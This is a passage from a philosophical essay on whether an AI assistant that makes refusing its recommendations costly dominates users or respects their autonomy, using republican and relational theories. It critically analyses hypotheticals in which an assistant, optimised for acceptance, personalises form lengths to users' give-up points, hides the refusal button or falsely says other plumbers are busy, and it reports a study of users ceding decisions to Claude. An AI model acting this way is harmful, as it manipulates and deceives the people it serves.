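In versions B and C, people at the company chose the six-minute delay. An assistant might also impose such a delay without anyone at the company choosing it. Suppose the provider trains it to raise the acceptance rate and lets it write its own questions. It learns that Ben abandons most forms after eight minutes and Anna after 15, so it makes each person's form take slightly longer than that. No employee wrote this rule or knows about it.

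Seth Lazar would say that this assistant itself exercises power. His test is whether a system makes decisions that materially affect people's prospects, options or attitudes in ways that its designers and deployers could not foresee and control. He thinks some chatbots already meet this test. For example, Anthropic trained its model Claude on a list of written principles that overlapped and sometimes conflicted, so the model had to do much of the interpreting. He thinks both the company and the model exercise power over users, and that this does not imply that the model is morally responsible.

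Pettit's definition of domination requires an agent with intentions, not just an exercise of power. Sparks and Jayaram's first reason for welcoming automation was that software has no intentions. They add in a footnote that their claims about blaming machines would not hold for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. Their first reason would fail for such a system too. They set this possibility aside as remote in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More recently, Hamilton has described algorithms themselves as able to interfere at will, while Maas attributes the power to the people who develop and deploy them.

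One argument for counting AI systems as possible dominators is that republicans already count corporations as agents because they form and pursue purposes. Excluding an AI system that did the same because it has no inner life seems hard to justify, since a company has none either. A critic could answer that a company's purposes ultimately belong to people, who can be ashamed or go to prison. But this shows at most that an AI system can't be blamed, and Orlando Lazar argues that a dominator need not be blameworthy. He suggests that white civil rights activists in the American South were in one sense in a dominating position over their Black comrades, without necessarily being to blame for it.

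A better objection is that a system can pursue a target without having an intention. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and dominates no one. The assistant that adjusts Ben's forms falls somewhere between a thermostat and a manager, and one way to judge which it is closer to is by how it reacts to resistance. People adapt to the weather as well as to managers, but the weather doesn't change to counter them. If Ben started completing every form on principle, a simple program might carry on as before, while a more capable system might bury the refusal button or tell him that the other plumbers were busy. He would then have much the same reason to be careful with it as with a manager who wanted the commission.

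Even then, the provider would also dominate users, because it can retrain the assistant or switch it off. It would be like a landowner whose steward decides which tenants get their roofs mended first. The tenants have reason to please the steward, but the owner can overrule or dismiss him, so they are subject to both.

The company might protest that it didn't know about the eight-minute rule. Danaher mentions the theorists Hoye and Monaghan, who call systems that govern people through large amounts of data "functionally agentless" because it is difficult to trace what they do to any person's instructions. He is willing to extend the idea of domination to cover such systems. But someone may still be able to stop a decision that no one can trace. Even if the company can't explain why Ben's form takes just over eight minutes, it can delete the form, and it knows that it controls the software.

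The case is harder when no one can intervene. If the bankrupt provider's software kept showing Ben the same six-minute form, Lovett's island would suggest that no one dominated him. But if the software went on studying Ben and lengthening the forms whenever he resisted, it would be odd to compare the software to malnourishment, because he would again have reason to worry about how it would respond.

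## When the power to set costs is arbitrary, and what contesting it requires

Republicans object to the provider's power over Ben only if that power is arbitrary. Pettit calls power arbitrary when nothing checks it, whereas in ordinary speech the word suggests that a decision is random or unfair. He warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference, because the second phrase implies that the interference is wrong. So people who disagree about whether the six-minute forms are justified can still agree about whether anything checks the provider.

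Power can be predictable and still be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a slave who learns to predict his master. Some discretionary power is not arbitrary. The US Federal Reserve uses its own judgement, but Congress gave it that discretion for known purposes and can hold it to them. Republican theorists have given three accounts of what counts as an adequate check on power. The accounts differ most on version B, where the provider adds the forms for the user's good.

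### Rules, interests and control

Lovett (2012) argues in *What counts as arbitrary power?* that arbitrariness is a matter of procedure. On his view, power stops being arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it, and everyone concerned knows what they are. This is close to the traditional idea of the rule of law, but it also covers private power.

A provider that can rewrite its own rules fails Lovett's test. But if its contract with users fixes the delay at six minutes and a court would enforce that contract, the provider seems to pass, even if it wrote the contract to earn commissions. The encyclopedia describes an extreme case, a community where known and non-arbitrary rules regulate life in the smallest detail. Most people wouldn't want to live there, and the encyclopedia presents this as a sign that we value non-interference for its own sake.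 Their reluctance could equally be a sign that known rules are too weak a check.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit held that power is arbitrary when it fails to track the "welfare and world-view" of the people it affects. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists three things this phrase could mean, with different results for version B. If it means people's objective interests, healthier groceries might justify the delay, but then a theory of freedom becomes a theory of the good life. If it means their preferences, the delay is arbitrary for anyone who would rather have crisps, and there is no obvious way to combine preferences when people disagree. If it means ideas that people come to share through well-organized discussion, as many republicans prefer, the answer depends on what they would decide, and they might accept a warning about salt but not a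 six-minute form.

Pettit (2006), in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, is more precise. The interests that count are those a person is disposed to avow, whether or not they ought to avow them. The power-holder must also be forced to track those interests, since it could otherwise do so by luck. In version B, the provider's staff may care about Ben's health as much as he does, but nothing forces them to. Pettit adds that a government must track its citizens' common interests, while a private party must track the interests of the person it interferes with. The provider therefore can't justify delaying Ben's crisps by appealing to public health if Ben wouldn't accept that reason. Pettit's model is the crew of Ulysses, who keep him tied to the mast because he told them to.

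Since 2012, Pettit has preferred to call such power "uncontrolled". According to the encyclopedia, this is only a clearer word for the same view. The 2006 article supports that reading, because it already describes non-arbitrary interference as controlled by the person who undergoes it. Still, the two terms can give different results when a third party constrains the provider. Suppose a health inspector makes the provider match every delay to goals that Ben has declared. The provider must now track Ben's interests, but Ben has no say over the inspector. Pettit's recent work includes a similar case, in which the life-savers on a beach have unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim. They would dominate the swimmers, presumably even if they used the power only to prevent drownings.

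The table applies the three accounts to versions A, B and C, with some variations in who constrains the provider.

| Version | Bound by known rules (Lovett) | Forced to track the user's interests (early Pettit) | Controlled by the user (later Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and the provider must cancel the delay if asked | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary |
| A, but the user can't cancel | Not arbitrary if the length is fixed | Arbitrary if the user's interests change | Arbitrary |
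| B, on the staff's judgement alone | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| B, under a contract that fixes the delay | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| B, under an inspector who enforces each user's goals | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary, unless users control the inspector |
| C, on the provider's decision alone | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| C, under a contract that fixes the delay | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |

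Version B, as first described, fails under every account because the length of the forms depends only on the opinions of the provider's staff. The accounts start to disagree once someone constrains the provider. Lovett's account awkwardly implies that a fixed delay is equally acceptable in B and C. Pettit's earlier formulation rules out C but would let a well-informed guardian manage Ben's diet.

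Control seems the right standard for a household assistant, since Ben is an adult with his own views about dinner, and the provider could easily let each user set their own delays. That standard is harder to apply when thousands of people share one system and want different things, because no one can have sole control. Known rules may be the most each person can get.

### The key to the cupboard

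Pettit's example of the locked drinks cupboard shows what control involves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she wants a drink on Tuesday night and asks for the keys, Bob will interfere by refusing. But he is following her instructions, and she can have the keys on Wednesday night.

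Version A could work the same way. A user who has asked for a delay on late-night takeaways might be able to cancel it with a day's notice. They would still face six minutes of forms when they craved pizza at 11pm. If they decided the arrangement was a mistake, they could end it by the following night.

Schmidt uses a similar example, with a locked candy cabinet, to distinguish control from consent. People can consent to someone's power over them and then have no further say in how that person uses it. Suppose that two years ago Ben ticked a box that let the provider "adjust the ordering process". Even if he understood what this meant, he can't withdraw his agreement now without giving up the assistant. A user in version A who can't cancel the delay has the same problem, although the delay was their own idea.

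Control doesn't require constant attention. Schmidt borrows Pettit's comparison with riding a horse. A rider can pull on the reins to turn the horse, or leave them slack because it is already going the right way. A rider who doesn't mind where the horse goes can let it wander and is still in control, as long as pulling on the reins would work. Similarly, Ben might choose his electricity tariff himself, leave the assistant's choice of plumber alone while he is happy with it, and let the assistant order any yoghurt.

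This resembles the provider's standby control in version D. Ben could step in if he disliked the groceries, and the provider could step in if it disliked his refusals, so we need to know which could overrule the other. Capasso's *Manipulation as digital invasion* cites Pettit's condition that people's influence over a government must not depend on the government's willingness "to play along". If Bob kept the keys after 24 hours, Andrea could force the cupboard open or complain to their friends. But if the provider can remove the cancel button in its next update, Ben can cancel the delay only as long as the provider lets him. He would need something outside the software to rely on, such as a legally enforceable contract.

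### The transparency argument

People can hardly control a power they don't know about. Several critics of nudging make this point, including the philosophers Daniel Hausman, Brynn Welch and Till Grüne-Yanoff, whom Schmidt discusses. Hausman and Welch compare a driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine with someone who brushes their teeth because of subliminal messages. The driver may resent the law but has chosen to obey it. The other person has lost some control over their own deliberation, which Hausman and Welch think may be a greater threat to liberty.

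They also answer the common defence that nudges are inevitable because every list has to be in some order. People may choose just as badly from a list that no one has arranged, but someone who arranges it on purpose is imposing their will on others. Grüne-Yanoff puts the objection in republican terms, and says that a government's mere authority to nudge already makes its citizens less free. Schmidt reconstructs the argument roughly as follows, using "alien control" to mean domination:

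1. Anyone with the power to nudge people has a power to influence their lives.
2. Such a power is alien control unless the people subject to it suitably control it, directly or indirectly.
3. They can suitably control it only if the power and its use are suitably transparent.
4. By its very nature, the power to nudge can't be suitably transparent.
5. So the people subject to it don't suitably control it.
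6. So the power to nudge is a source of alien control.

The second and third steps are not specific to nudges, so they apply equally to a provider that steers people with forms. The argument depends on the fourth step, which Schmidt rejects.

One reason to accept that step is that nudges might stop working once people notice them, so nudgers would have to keep them secret. But Schmidt cites an experiment on advance directives, the instructions people leave about their medical care in case they become too ill to decide. Telling people about the default did not weaken its effect. People who notice a nudge may also follow it because they agree with it, as Schmidt did when he realized that his employer had enrolled him in a pension by default. Others may refuse out of irritation, but he expects them to be fewer. Even if openness made nudges somewhat less effective, he would accept that.

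Secrecy matters even less for the assistant's forms, which take Ben just as long when he knows why they are there.

The other reason to accept the fourth step is that the necessary transparency may be too demanding. Announcing the general method isn't enough. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a government that openly says it will use subliminal advertising to reduce violent crime, and object that nobody could monitor what it was doing. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that people must know about each instance of nudging as it happens. Schmidt replies that this requirement is too strict, since an absent-minded person might miss even an obvious nudge.

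Schmidt adopts a standard from the philosopher Luc Bovens, under which a nudge is transparent enough if a watchful person could detect each instance of it and understand the intention behind it with reasonable effort. People accept this level of transparency in other policies. Most European shoppers couldn't say how subsidies and tariffs affect the price of their vegetables, but they could find out. A cafeteria that puts the fruit first is much easier to understand. Schmidt also wants governments to explain how and why they nudge, both before a policy starts and while it continues, because citizens need to keep control of it.

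This is a sensible standard for public policy, and most nudges could probably meet it, though Schmidt admits that subtle changes in wording may be harder to spot. He thinks companies usually don't meet it, since they seldom reveal their marketing strategies or the reasons behind them. This is part of his case for public rules that limit private steering.

### When every user gets a different form

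Schmidt's standard relies on inference. A watchful person who has read that cafeterias rearrange their food can recognize the method at the next lunch counter. But suppose the assistant's provider announces that it "adapts forms to each user". Ben can time his form at just over eight minutes, but he doesn't know whether the plumber needs all that information, whether everyone's form takes that long, or whether his was made that long because he tends to give up after eight minutes. Anna's form takes over 15 minutes, but that may be because she has an older house and a more complicated leak.

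Comparing two users therefore helps little, but comparing many might help more. Suppose the time needed to complete a form varies for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of three minutes, and the provider adds one minute for people who often refuse. If each person timed one form, a researcher would need about 140 frequent refusers and 140 other users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Volunteers could collect the times automatically with a browser extension like the one in the cookie experiment.

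Even this comparison could fail if the provider tailored the forms more closely. Lengthening them for patient users and shortening them for impatient ones might leave the average unchanged. Researchers would then need test accounts or the provider's own records.

Capasso discusses nudges of this kind, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hypernudges" because they use large amounts of data to target people more effectively. In one of Capasso's examples, Facebook changed many users' news feeds for an experiment without telling them. Each user saw only their own feed, so even a watchful person had nothing to compare it with.

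Schmidt's reply can still work under personalization, but only if an organization that can see many people's forms replaces the watchful person. This changes his theory only slightly, since he already allows control to be indirect, but it is a bigger change in practice because how much effort is "reasonable" now depends on access to records that the provider holds.

Capasso argues that transparency would not be enough anyway, and lists four features, any one of which makes a digital nudge dominating:

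- It does not track the person's interests.
- It distorts options that the person values.
- It exposes the person to misrepresentation that they don't control.
- It leaves the person no way to check and counter it.

A completely honest provider in version B might avoid the first three features and still have the fourth. The first seems too strict a test by itself, since it would condemn a prompt to buy crisps even if Ben could turn the prompt off for good with one tap. Ben would control that prompt, though he might not welcome it.

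Knowing about the monitoring can also add to the harm. Capasso quotes Pettit's remark that people are further inhibited when they know someone is monitoring them and can do nothing about it. In version D, Ben held back some of his refusals only because he knew the provider was counting them.

### What contesting a decision requires

If knowing about a power doesn't give people control over it, they also need to be able to contest it. A power is contestable when the people subject to it can challenge its use effectively and get it changed. Pettit, who developed the idea for governments, argues that elections are too blunt to keep officials under control, because a government with majority support can still ignore everyone else. He therefore wants citizens to be informed about what their government does and able to challenge it in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

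The political theorist Ugur Aytac summarizes Pettit's account of contestation in *Digital Domination: Social Media and Contestatory Democracy*. People have to watch for objectionable policies and be ready to organize against them, and they need a forum where their objections receive "a proper hearing". Officials and citizens who expect to be challenged get used to offering reasons that others can accept. Over time, some of these reasons become settled norms, and proposals that violate them are no longer considered. Citizens can then control a government to some extent without agreeing on a common plan.

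In the assistant's case, Ben might suspect that his forms are longer because he often refuses. To contest this, he needs notice, since he can't object to an adjustment he has never heard of. He also needs evidence, such as the length of other people's forms. He needs a forum where someone with no share in the commission will hear him and give reasons for the decision, and the forum must have the power to make the provider shorten the forms.

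Each of these is little use without the others. A customer service department might answer Ben within the hour, apologize and change nothing. A court could order the provider to change the forms, but Ben would have to prove his case, and the provider has the records he would need. Publishing the records would not help much if no one had to act on them.

Ben doesn't have to win for the decision to be contestable. Every law disappoints some people, and under Pettit's "tough-luck test" they should have reason to think they were unlucky and no reason to suspect that a hostile or indifferent will was behind the decision. If the forum found that the questions protected users from fraudulent plumbers, and it had taken Ben's objection as seriously as anyone else's, he could be annoyed without feeling wronged.

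Pettit also expects decision-makers to rely on considerations that all sides regard as relevant. Preventing fraud clearly qualifies, but the provider's wish for more commission does not. The provider might reply that commissions keep the assistant free, which many users would consider relevant. The forum would then have to ask whether the assistant could stay free with shorter forms or no forms at all.

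Having to give reasons in public is a weaker safeguard. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that no institution should adopt a nudge it would be unwilling to defend publicly. Capasso attributes to Yeung the objection that technology companies openly defend their practices without much concern for the consequences. A provider could publicly defend its forms by saying "many apps do this," but users would be no better able to change them.

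If competition has forced every provider to use forms, Ben may have nobody to accuse of wrongdoing. Pettit thinks Ben can still complain to whoever is able to put things right, which may be a bystander such as the state. A forum that could only punish misconduct would have to turn Ben away, so the forum that hears complaints like his should also be able to consider whether the rules of the market need to change.

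### Power over the means of complaint

Aytac's argument is about companies that control how people contest things. Pettit classifies domination by its source, calling it public if it comes from the state and private if it comes from anyone else. Aytac proposes to classify it by the choices it affects. A husband who controls his wife's life at home dominates her privately, but if he can also stop her from exercising her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen, which Aytac calls quasi-public domination.

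He thinks social media companies have this kind of power because they can remove political posts, largely at their own discretion, and can rank posts so that people mostly see those they agree with, which makes it harder to have a reasoned discussion with people who disagree. No one is forbidden to have that discussion, but it takes more effort, much as the assistant's forms make it harder to hire another plumber. How serious the ranking problem is depends on how much ranking divides people, but the companies have the power to rank posts either way.

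A household assistant that only ordered groceries would have no such power. But if it also handled Ben's messages, it could let him post a five-star review of the provider in one tap but make him answer questions for six minutes before it sent a letter to a consumer group.

Letting a provider set the cost of contesting its own costs leads to a regress. Suppose Ben can object to how long an AI assistant's forms take only by filling in a complaint form, which takes 30 minutes. If he thinks that is too long, he can complain about the complaint form, which takes an hour. The provider sets the length of every form, so Ben can contest the time he has lost only by spending more time.

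The complaint form doesn't have to be long to deter him, even from a complaint that could end all the forms and save him 73 hours a year. If the complaint had a 1% chance of success, he could expect it to save him about 44 minutes in the first year, so a 45-minute form would be just long enough to put him off. The provider could also deter him with a shorter form by making complaints less likely to succeed.

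The calculation is very different for users as a group. If the provider has 100,000 users like Ben, the forms take 7.3 million hours a year, and a 1% chance of ending them is worth 73,000 hours. Someone complaining on behalf of everyone would have good reason to complete almost any form. But each user has reason to leave the work to someone else, and if all of them do, the provider receives no complaints. It may then mistake the silence for satisfaction, just as it may mistake Ben's acceptances for agreement.

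### Stopping the regress

The regress stops when Ben reaches a step whose cost the provider can't set. For example, an independent ombudsman might accept complaints by phone. Calling would still take some effort, which may usefully discourage frivolous complaints, but the provider couldn't make calling harder.

Pettit deals with a similar problem in government. Officials who could change the rules for challenging them would soon be impossible to challenge, so he wants to protect those rules from ordinary politics. Changing them might require a referendum, perhaps with more than a simple majority. For the assistant, the equivalent would be to let the provider redesign anything except the way users challenge it.

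Users don't all have to complain themselves. Pettit (2024) lists "arms-length protest" among the ways to contest a government, meaning that independent groups, inspectorates and citizen assemblies act on people's behalf. His list also includes citizens who are ready to protest but have no need to. A consumer group could spend weeks on a complaint that no single user would spend an hour on, and it could gather the hundreds of timings needed to detect personalized delays. But it would have to choose its cases, and would probably investigate electricity tariffs before yoghurt.

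A more drastic solution is to have every delay lapse after 90 days unless an outside body renews it. The provider would then have to do the paperwork to keep a delay, and users would be free of the forms without having to complain.

All these solutions give power to someone else, who might misuse it. Public bodies can also make people do extra work, as US disability claimants found when Social Security offices closed. An ombudsman earns no commission from Ben's acceptances, so it has less reason than the provider to make complaining difficult, but a small budget could still make it difficult. Adding a second ombudsman to hear complaints about the first would only repeat the problem.

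Pettit answers the old question of who guards the guardians by proposing that there be no final guardian. The independent authorities he recommends monitor the elected government and one another, and citizens stay ready to challenge them all. In the assistant's case, a court could hear complaints about the ombudsman, journalists could report on the court, and voters could replace the legislators who had underfunded the court and the ombudsman, so no one would be beyond challenge.

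A circle can fail if everyone in it depends on the same company. Aytac warns that republicans tend to overestimate what the state can do about private power, because private power can affect how well the political system works. If most people used one provider's assistant to read the news, contact the ombudsman and organize with other users, the provider could slow down all three. People therefore need at least some ways to complain that don't involve the assistant.

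Even a state that works well may leave the forms alone. Pettit accepts that a government sometimes has no authority to act against private domination, for instance because an unregulated workplace brings benefits that citizens share an interest in keeping. Ben might lose his case for a similar reason if most users preferred a free assistant with forms to a paid one without them. Pettit denies that such a ruling would make the provider's power less arbitrary. That power is arbitrary unless something forces the provider to track Ben's interests, and a government's decision not to intervene doesn't do that. Ben would still have grounds to complain, and he could try again if other users changed their minds.

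## Whether costly deviation respects autonomy

If Ben loses his case because most users prefer a free assistant with forms, republicans would still call him unfree. But he might still be autonomous, since autonomy mainly concerns whether his desires are his own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own and whether autonomy requires anything else, so they would also disagree about whether the six-minute forms respect his autonomy.

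People can govern most of their lives and still lose control of one part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be autonomous in general but unable to control their smoking. A household assistant is unlikely to take away Ben's autonomy in general, but it might leave him less in charge of the ten decisions it handles.

### Acting on motives one endorses

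Volitional accounts, which base autonomy on a person's own will, often start from Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires. A user might want a pizza late at night and also want not to act on that craving. Frankfurt held that people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to act on and wholeheartedly side with. He was writing about freedom of the will, but philosophers have since used his view as a model of autonomy.

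Version A does very well by this standard, since the delay helps the user act on the desire they side with. Version C is harder to judge. If Ben hires the recommended plumber to avoid spending six minutes on forms, he seems to be acting on a motive he endorses, because he probably doesn't mind wanting to save time, even though he resents the forms. But a man who hands his wallet to a robber to stay alive also endorses his motive, and few people would say he is governing his own life.

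A defender of Frankfurt's approach could reply that the man doesn't want to be moved by a robber's threats, and that Ben doesn't want a company's forms to determine whom he hires. The verdict then depends on Ben's attitude to the forms as well as to saving time, and he can't have an informed attitude until he knows about the commission.

The encyclopedia describes two further difficulties, which depend on what "identifying" with a desire means. If it means acknowledging the desire, an addict who admits to a craving is autonomous when giving in to it. If it means approving of the desire, Ben isn't autonomous when he avoids paperwork out of a laziness he dislikes, although the laziness is entirely his own.

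Infinite regress is also a threat. Suppose the assistant spends a year telling Ben that sensible people don't fuss about plumbers, until he is proud of not fussing. His pride is now as suspect as his choice of plumber, and asking whether he approves of his pride raises the same doubt about that approval. John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore look at how people acquired their motives. On their approach, it matters whether Ben became less fussy by thinking it over or through pressure he never noticed.

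Gerald Dworkin dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he requires, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they identify with them. Under this looser requirement, users who accept recommendations without thinking can still count as autonomous, as long as they could stop and think.

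### Having enough worthwhile options

Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, supposes that no one pushed or tricked him. The man may reason well and know his own mind, but he can't lead his life on his own terms because he has only trivial choices. Wall then considers people who have hardly any significant options but happen to get the life they would have chosen. They may be satisfied, but they have no control over whether they get what they want.

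The assistant could put its users in this position if each form took 30 minutes, because a user with 24 spare minutes couldn't complete even one without giving something up. A user who agreed with all ten recommendations would still get everything they wanted, but they would have no control over it. With six-minute forms, users can refuse the four recommendations they care about most. Ben strongly disagrees with only two a day, so he probably has an adequate range of options.

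Wall thinks people usually set the standard of adequacy too low, but he denies that more options are always better. Some options are so enticing that they draw people away from their own plans, as the Sirens would have drawn Ulysses. A one-tap order of crisps at midnight might do this on a small scale, and version A removes such an option at the user's request. Version E adds ten quick options, which could lead users to stop considering slower ones.

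Wall thinks it matters less than people commonly suppose whether a person or nature obstructs an option. Versions C and E are therefore much alike if we consider only the value of the options. Raz's independence condition could distinguish them, because in C someone is trying to influence the user. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that his account of autonomy is deeply relational in its treatment of coercion, perhaps more so than other readers have noticed. The forms are probably too mild to be coercive, so Raz's verdict on C may depend on whether they are manipulative.

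### Living under someone else's rule

Relational accounts give independence a larger role. Marina Oshana, Natalie Stoljar and Paul Benson hold that people are not autonomous if others severely constrain how they form their desires and plans, even if they entered that situation voluntarily. Wall finds a similar idea in John Stuart Mill's criticism of polygamous marriage among Mormons. Mill believed the women entered these marriages freely, but he still compared their position to slavery. In Wall's terms, the women had chosen their lives autonomously but were not living autonomous lives.

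Not every commitment has this result. People also direct their own lives by binding themselves, as they do in an ordinary marriage. A user in version A who agrees to a year of delays on late-night takeaways has given up very little, even if they can't cancel. They would give up much more by permanently handing over all ten decisions.

A relational account also does not require people to manage by themselves. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), which reviews research on assistive technology, distinguishes autonomy from independence and argues that relying on others by choice can preserve autonomy. It recommends asking who sets the terms on which a technology works and what users can do if they object. By that test, version D is a problem because the provider alone sets the terms, even though users can choose with one tap.

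The table gives a verdict for each version. The middle column considers only Raz's condition of adequate options, not his full account.

| Version | Endorsed motives | Adequate options | Not under another's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user asked for the delay | Respects autonomy | Respects it | Respects it if the user can cancel |
| B: imposed for the user's good | Depends on whether the user endorses the steering | Enough for most users | Does not respect it |
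| C: imposed for profit | As in B, but users who learn of the commission are less likely to endorse it | Enough for most users | Does not respect it |
| D: no delay, but the provider could add one | Respects it unless users hold back to avoid the forms | Respects it | Does not respect it |
| E: other choices were always slow | Respects it | Enough for most users, and more than before | No one imposed the delay, but the provider has the same power as in D |

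Critics say that relational accounts build a particular political outlook into the definition of autonomy. On these accounts, a nun who takes a vow of obedience after years of thought would not be autonomous, however firmly she endorsed the vow. Fabian Freyenhagen replies that a theory can include some values as long as reasonable people with different outlooks could accept them. The criticism has less force in the case of a grocery assistant, since few people would want obedience to one to be part of their way of life.

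### Clara and David

A user can be free without acting autonomously, and the reverse is also possible. Clara's contract forbids the provider to slow down any choice, a court would enforce it, and every choice takes one tap, so no one dominates her. But she accepts all ten recommendations every day without reading them. David's provider is accountable to no one and could add forms at any time, but he reads each recommendation, compares it with two alternatives, and accepts all ten for reasons he can explain.

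A republican would call Clara free and David unfree. On a volitional account, David is clearly autonomous, but Clara's autonomy depends on what she would do if a recommendation went against her values. Suppose she is a vegetarian and the assistant recommends sausages. If she would notice before dinner and correct it, she still governs her shopping, as a manager can run an office by handling only the exceptions. If she would just cook the sausages, her groceries no longer express her values, however good her contract is. *Situating Vulnerability* calls a similar process "substitution", in which a system gradually takes over functions that belonged to the user.

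Oshana's approach would count David as lacking autonomy, at least if his provider's power was severe enough. This seems wrong. He has a complaint about the terms on which he makes his choices, but the choices are still his own. Calling him non-autonomous mostly restates the republican complaint.

Relational theorists have good reason to examine David's endorsement closely. If he knows his provider punishes refusals, he may have talked himself into agreeing, and he might not be able to tell. His agreement would be more convincing if he had sometimes refused when refusing was safe.

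### What people hand over without any forms

Clara is the more realistic of the two, and there is now some evidence about people like her, though in more personal matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

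Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as those about technical work, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

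| Type of distortion | A severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI to say what is right | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

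Mild cases of each type were much more common, appearing in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In a typical case involving actions, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Some users sent them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

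These users could have disagreed by typing a sentence instead of filling in a six-minute form, but most of them asked Claude what to do and accepted the answer. Anthropic's summary describes people giving up control voluntarily, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". Making refusal easy is not enough to keep people in charge of their decisions. However, Sharma and colleagues say that deference becomes disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with a person's values, so Clara could let the assistant choose her yoghurt without concern.

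The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Training an assistant to maximize approval could therefore make it worse for autonomy. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores an assistant's answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. It neither encouraged nor discouraged those answers.

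The figures are rough. They cover one product, made by a company that employed two of the paper's four authors. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they might have missed users who regretted a message the next day. Users who give ratings may also be unusual. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who gave ratings caused the rise.

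The definition also omits who controls the assistant, covering only what users believe, value and do. By that definition, David would count as fully empowered, and so would Ben in version D if he accepted only what he wanted. Someone who thinks autonomy includes not being under another's rule would need a study that looked at contracts and software updates as well as conversations.

### Open costs and hidden influence

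Openly making an option take more effort might seem more respectful than influencing the user covertly, because the user can see the extra effort and decide whether it is worthwhile. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) supports this view. It defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

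On this definition, putting healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulative because it works without the shopper noticing, but a six-minute form that everyone understands is not. Susser and colleagues note that some "dark patterns", designs that push users to act against their own interests, aren't manipulative because they inconvenience people openly. But they also mention a rival theory that describes the forms almost exactly, on which manipulation is a kind of pressure that makes refusal costly without being strong enough to coerce.

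Susser and colleagues focus on hidden influence because people can take account of an influence they know about. Ben can weigh six minutes against a better plumber, explain his decision afterwards and complain about the forms. If the assistant secretly ranked the plumbers to suit the provider, he would think he was choosing for his own reasons when he was partly acting on someone else's. Susser and colleagues say that people feel "played" when they later discover such influence.

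So an open burden respects a person's reason better than a hidden influence does, but coercion is usually open too. A robber wants his victim to understand the threat and respond sensibly. A provider that is open about its forms lets Ben reason about the burden, but that doesn't entitle it to impose the burden. Ben might even prefer a hidden influence in some cases, since a list with the provider's favourite at the top would spare him the 73 hours a year he spends on forms.

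### Costs that seem to come from nobody

People can often see how much effort an option takes without knowing why it takes that much. In version C, Ben knows that hiring a different plumber takes six minutes, but he may assume that plumbers need all those details. He would then think he was in version E. Whether the influence is hidden depends on what he needs to know to take account of it.

He already knows enough to decide whether to spend the six minutes. But if he knew that the provider had added the forms to earn a commission, he might trust the recommendation less, complain, look for another assistant or refuse on principle. Susser and colleagues say that merely telling people they are targets of manipulation doesn't neutralize it. People also need to know who is trying to influence them, how and why.

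An experiment could separate the visible part of the influence from the hidden part. Suppose users accept 50% of recommendations when refusing takes one tap and 80% when it takes six minutes of unexplained forms. The provider then adds a notice saying that it created the forms to earn more commission, and acceptance falls to 70%. Of the 30 extra percentage points, 20 come from a burden that users understand, and 10 depend on their not knowing who imposed it or why. Some users may refuse out of annoyance after reading the notice, but it is reasonable to be annoyed at having to spend time on forms that exist to increase the provider's commission.

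If someone deliberately makes an option harder to choose and benefits when users don't realize that anyone did, the difficulty is partly hidden. This fits Susser and colleagues' suggestion that manipulation may come in degrees. The manipulation is more serious if the provider sets each form's length by when that user tends to give up, because the provider then exploits a personal weakness as well as concealing its purpose.

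A notice may not work for long. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing familiar technology. After a few months, Ben might skip past the notice and assume the six minutes are unavoidable. *Behind the Paper* adds that when people don't see an influence, they go on attributing the decision entirely to themselves, as Ben would if he told a friend that he has never been fussy about plumbers.

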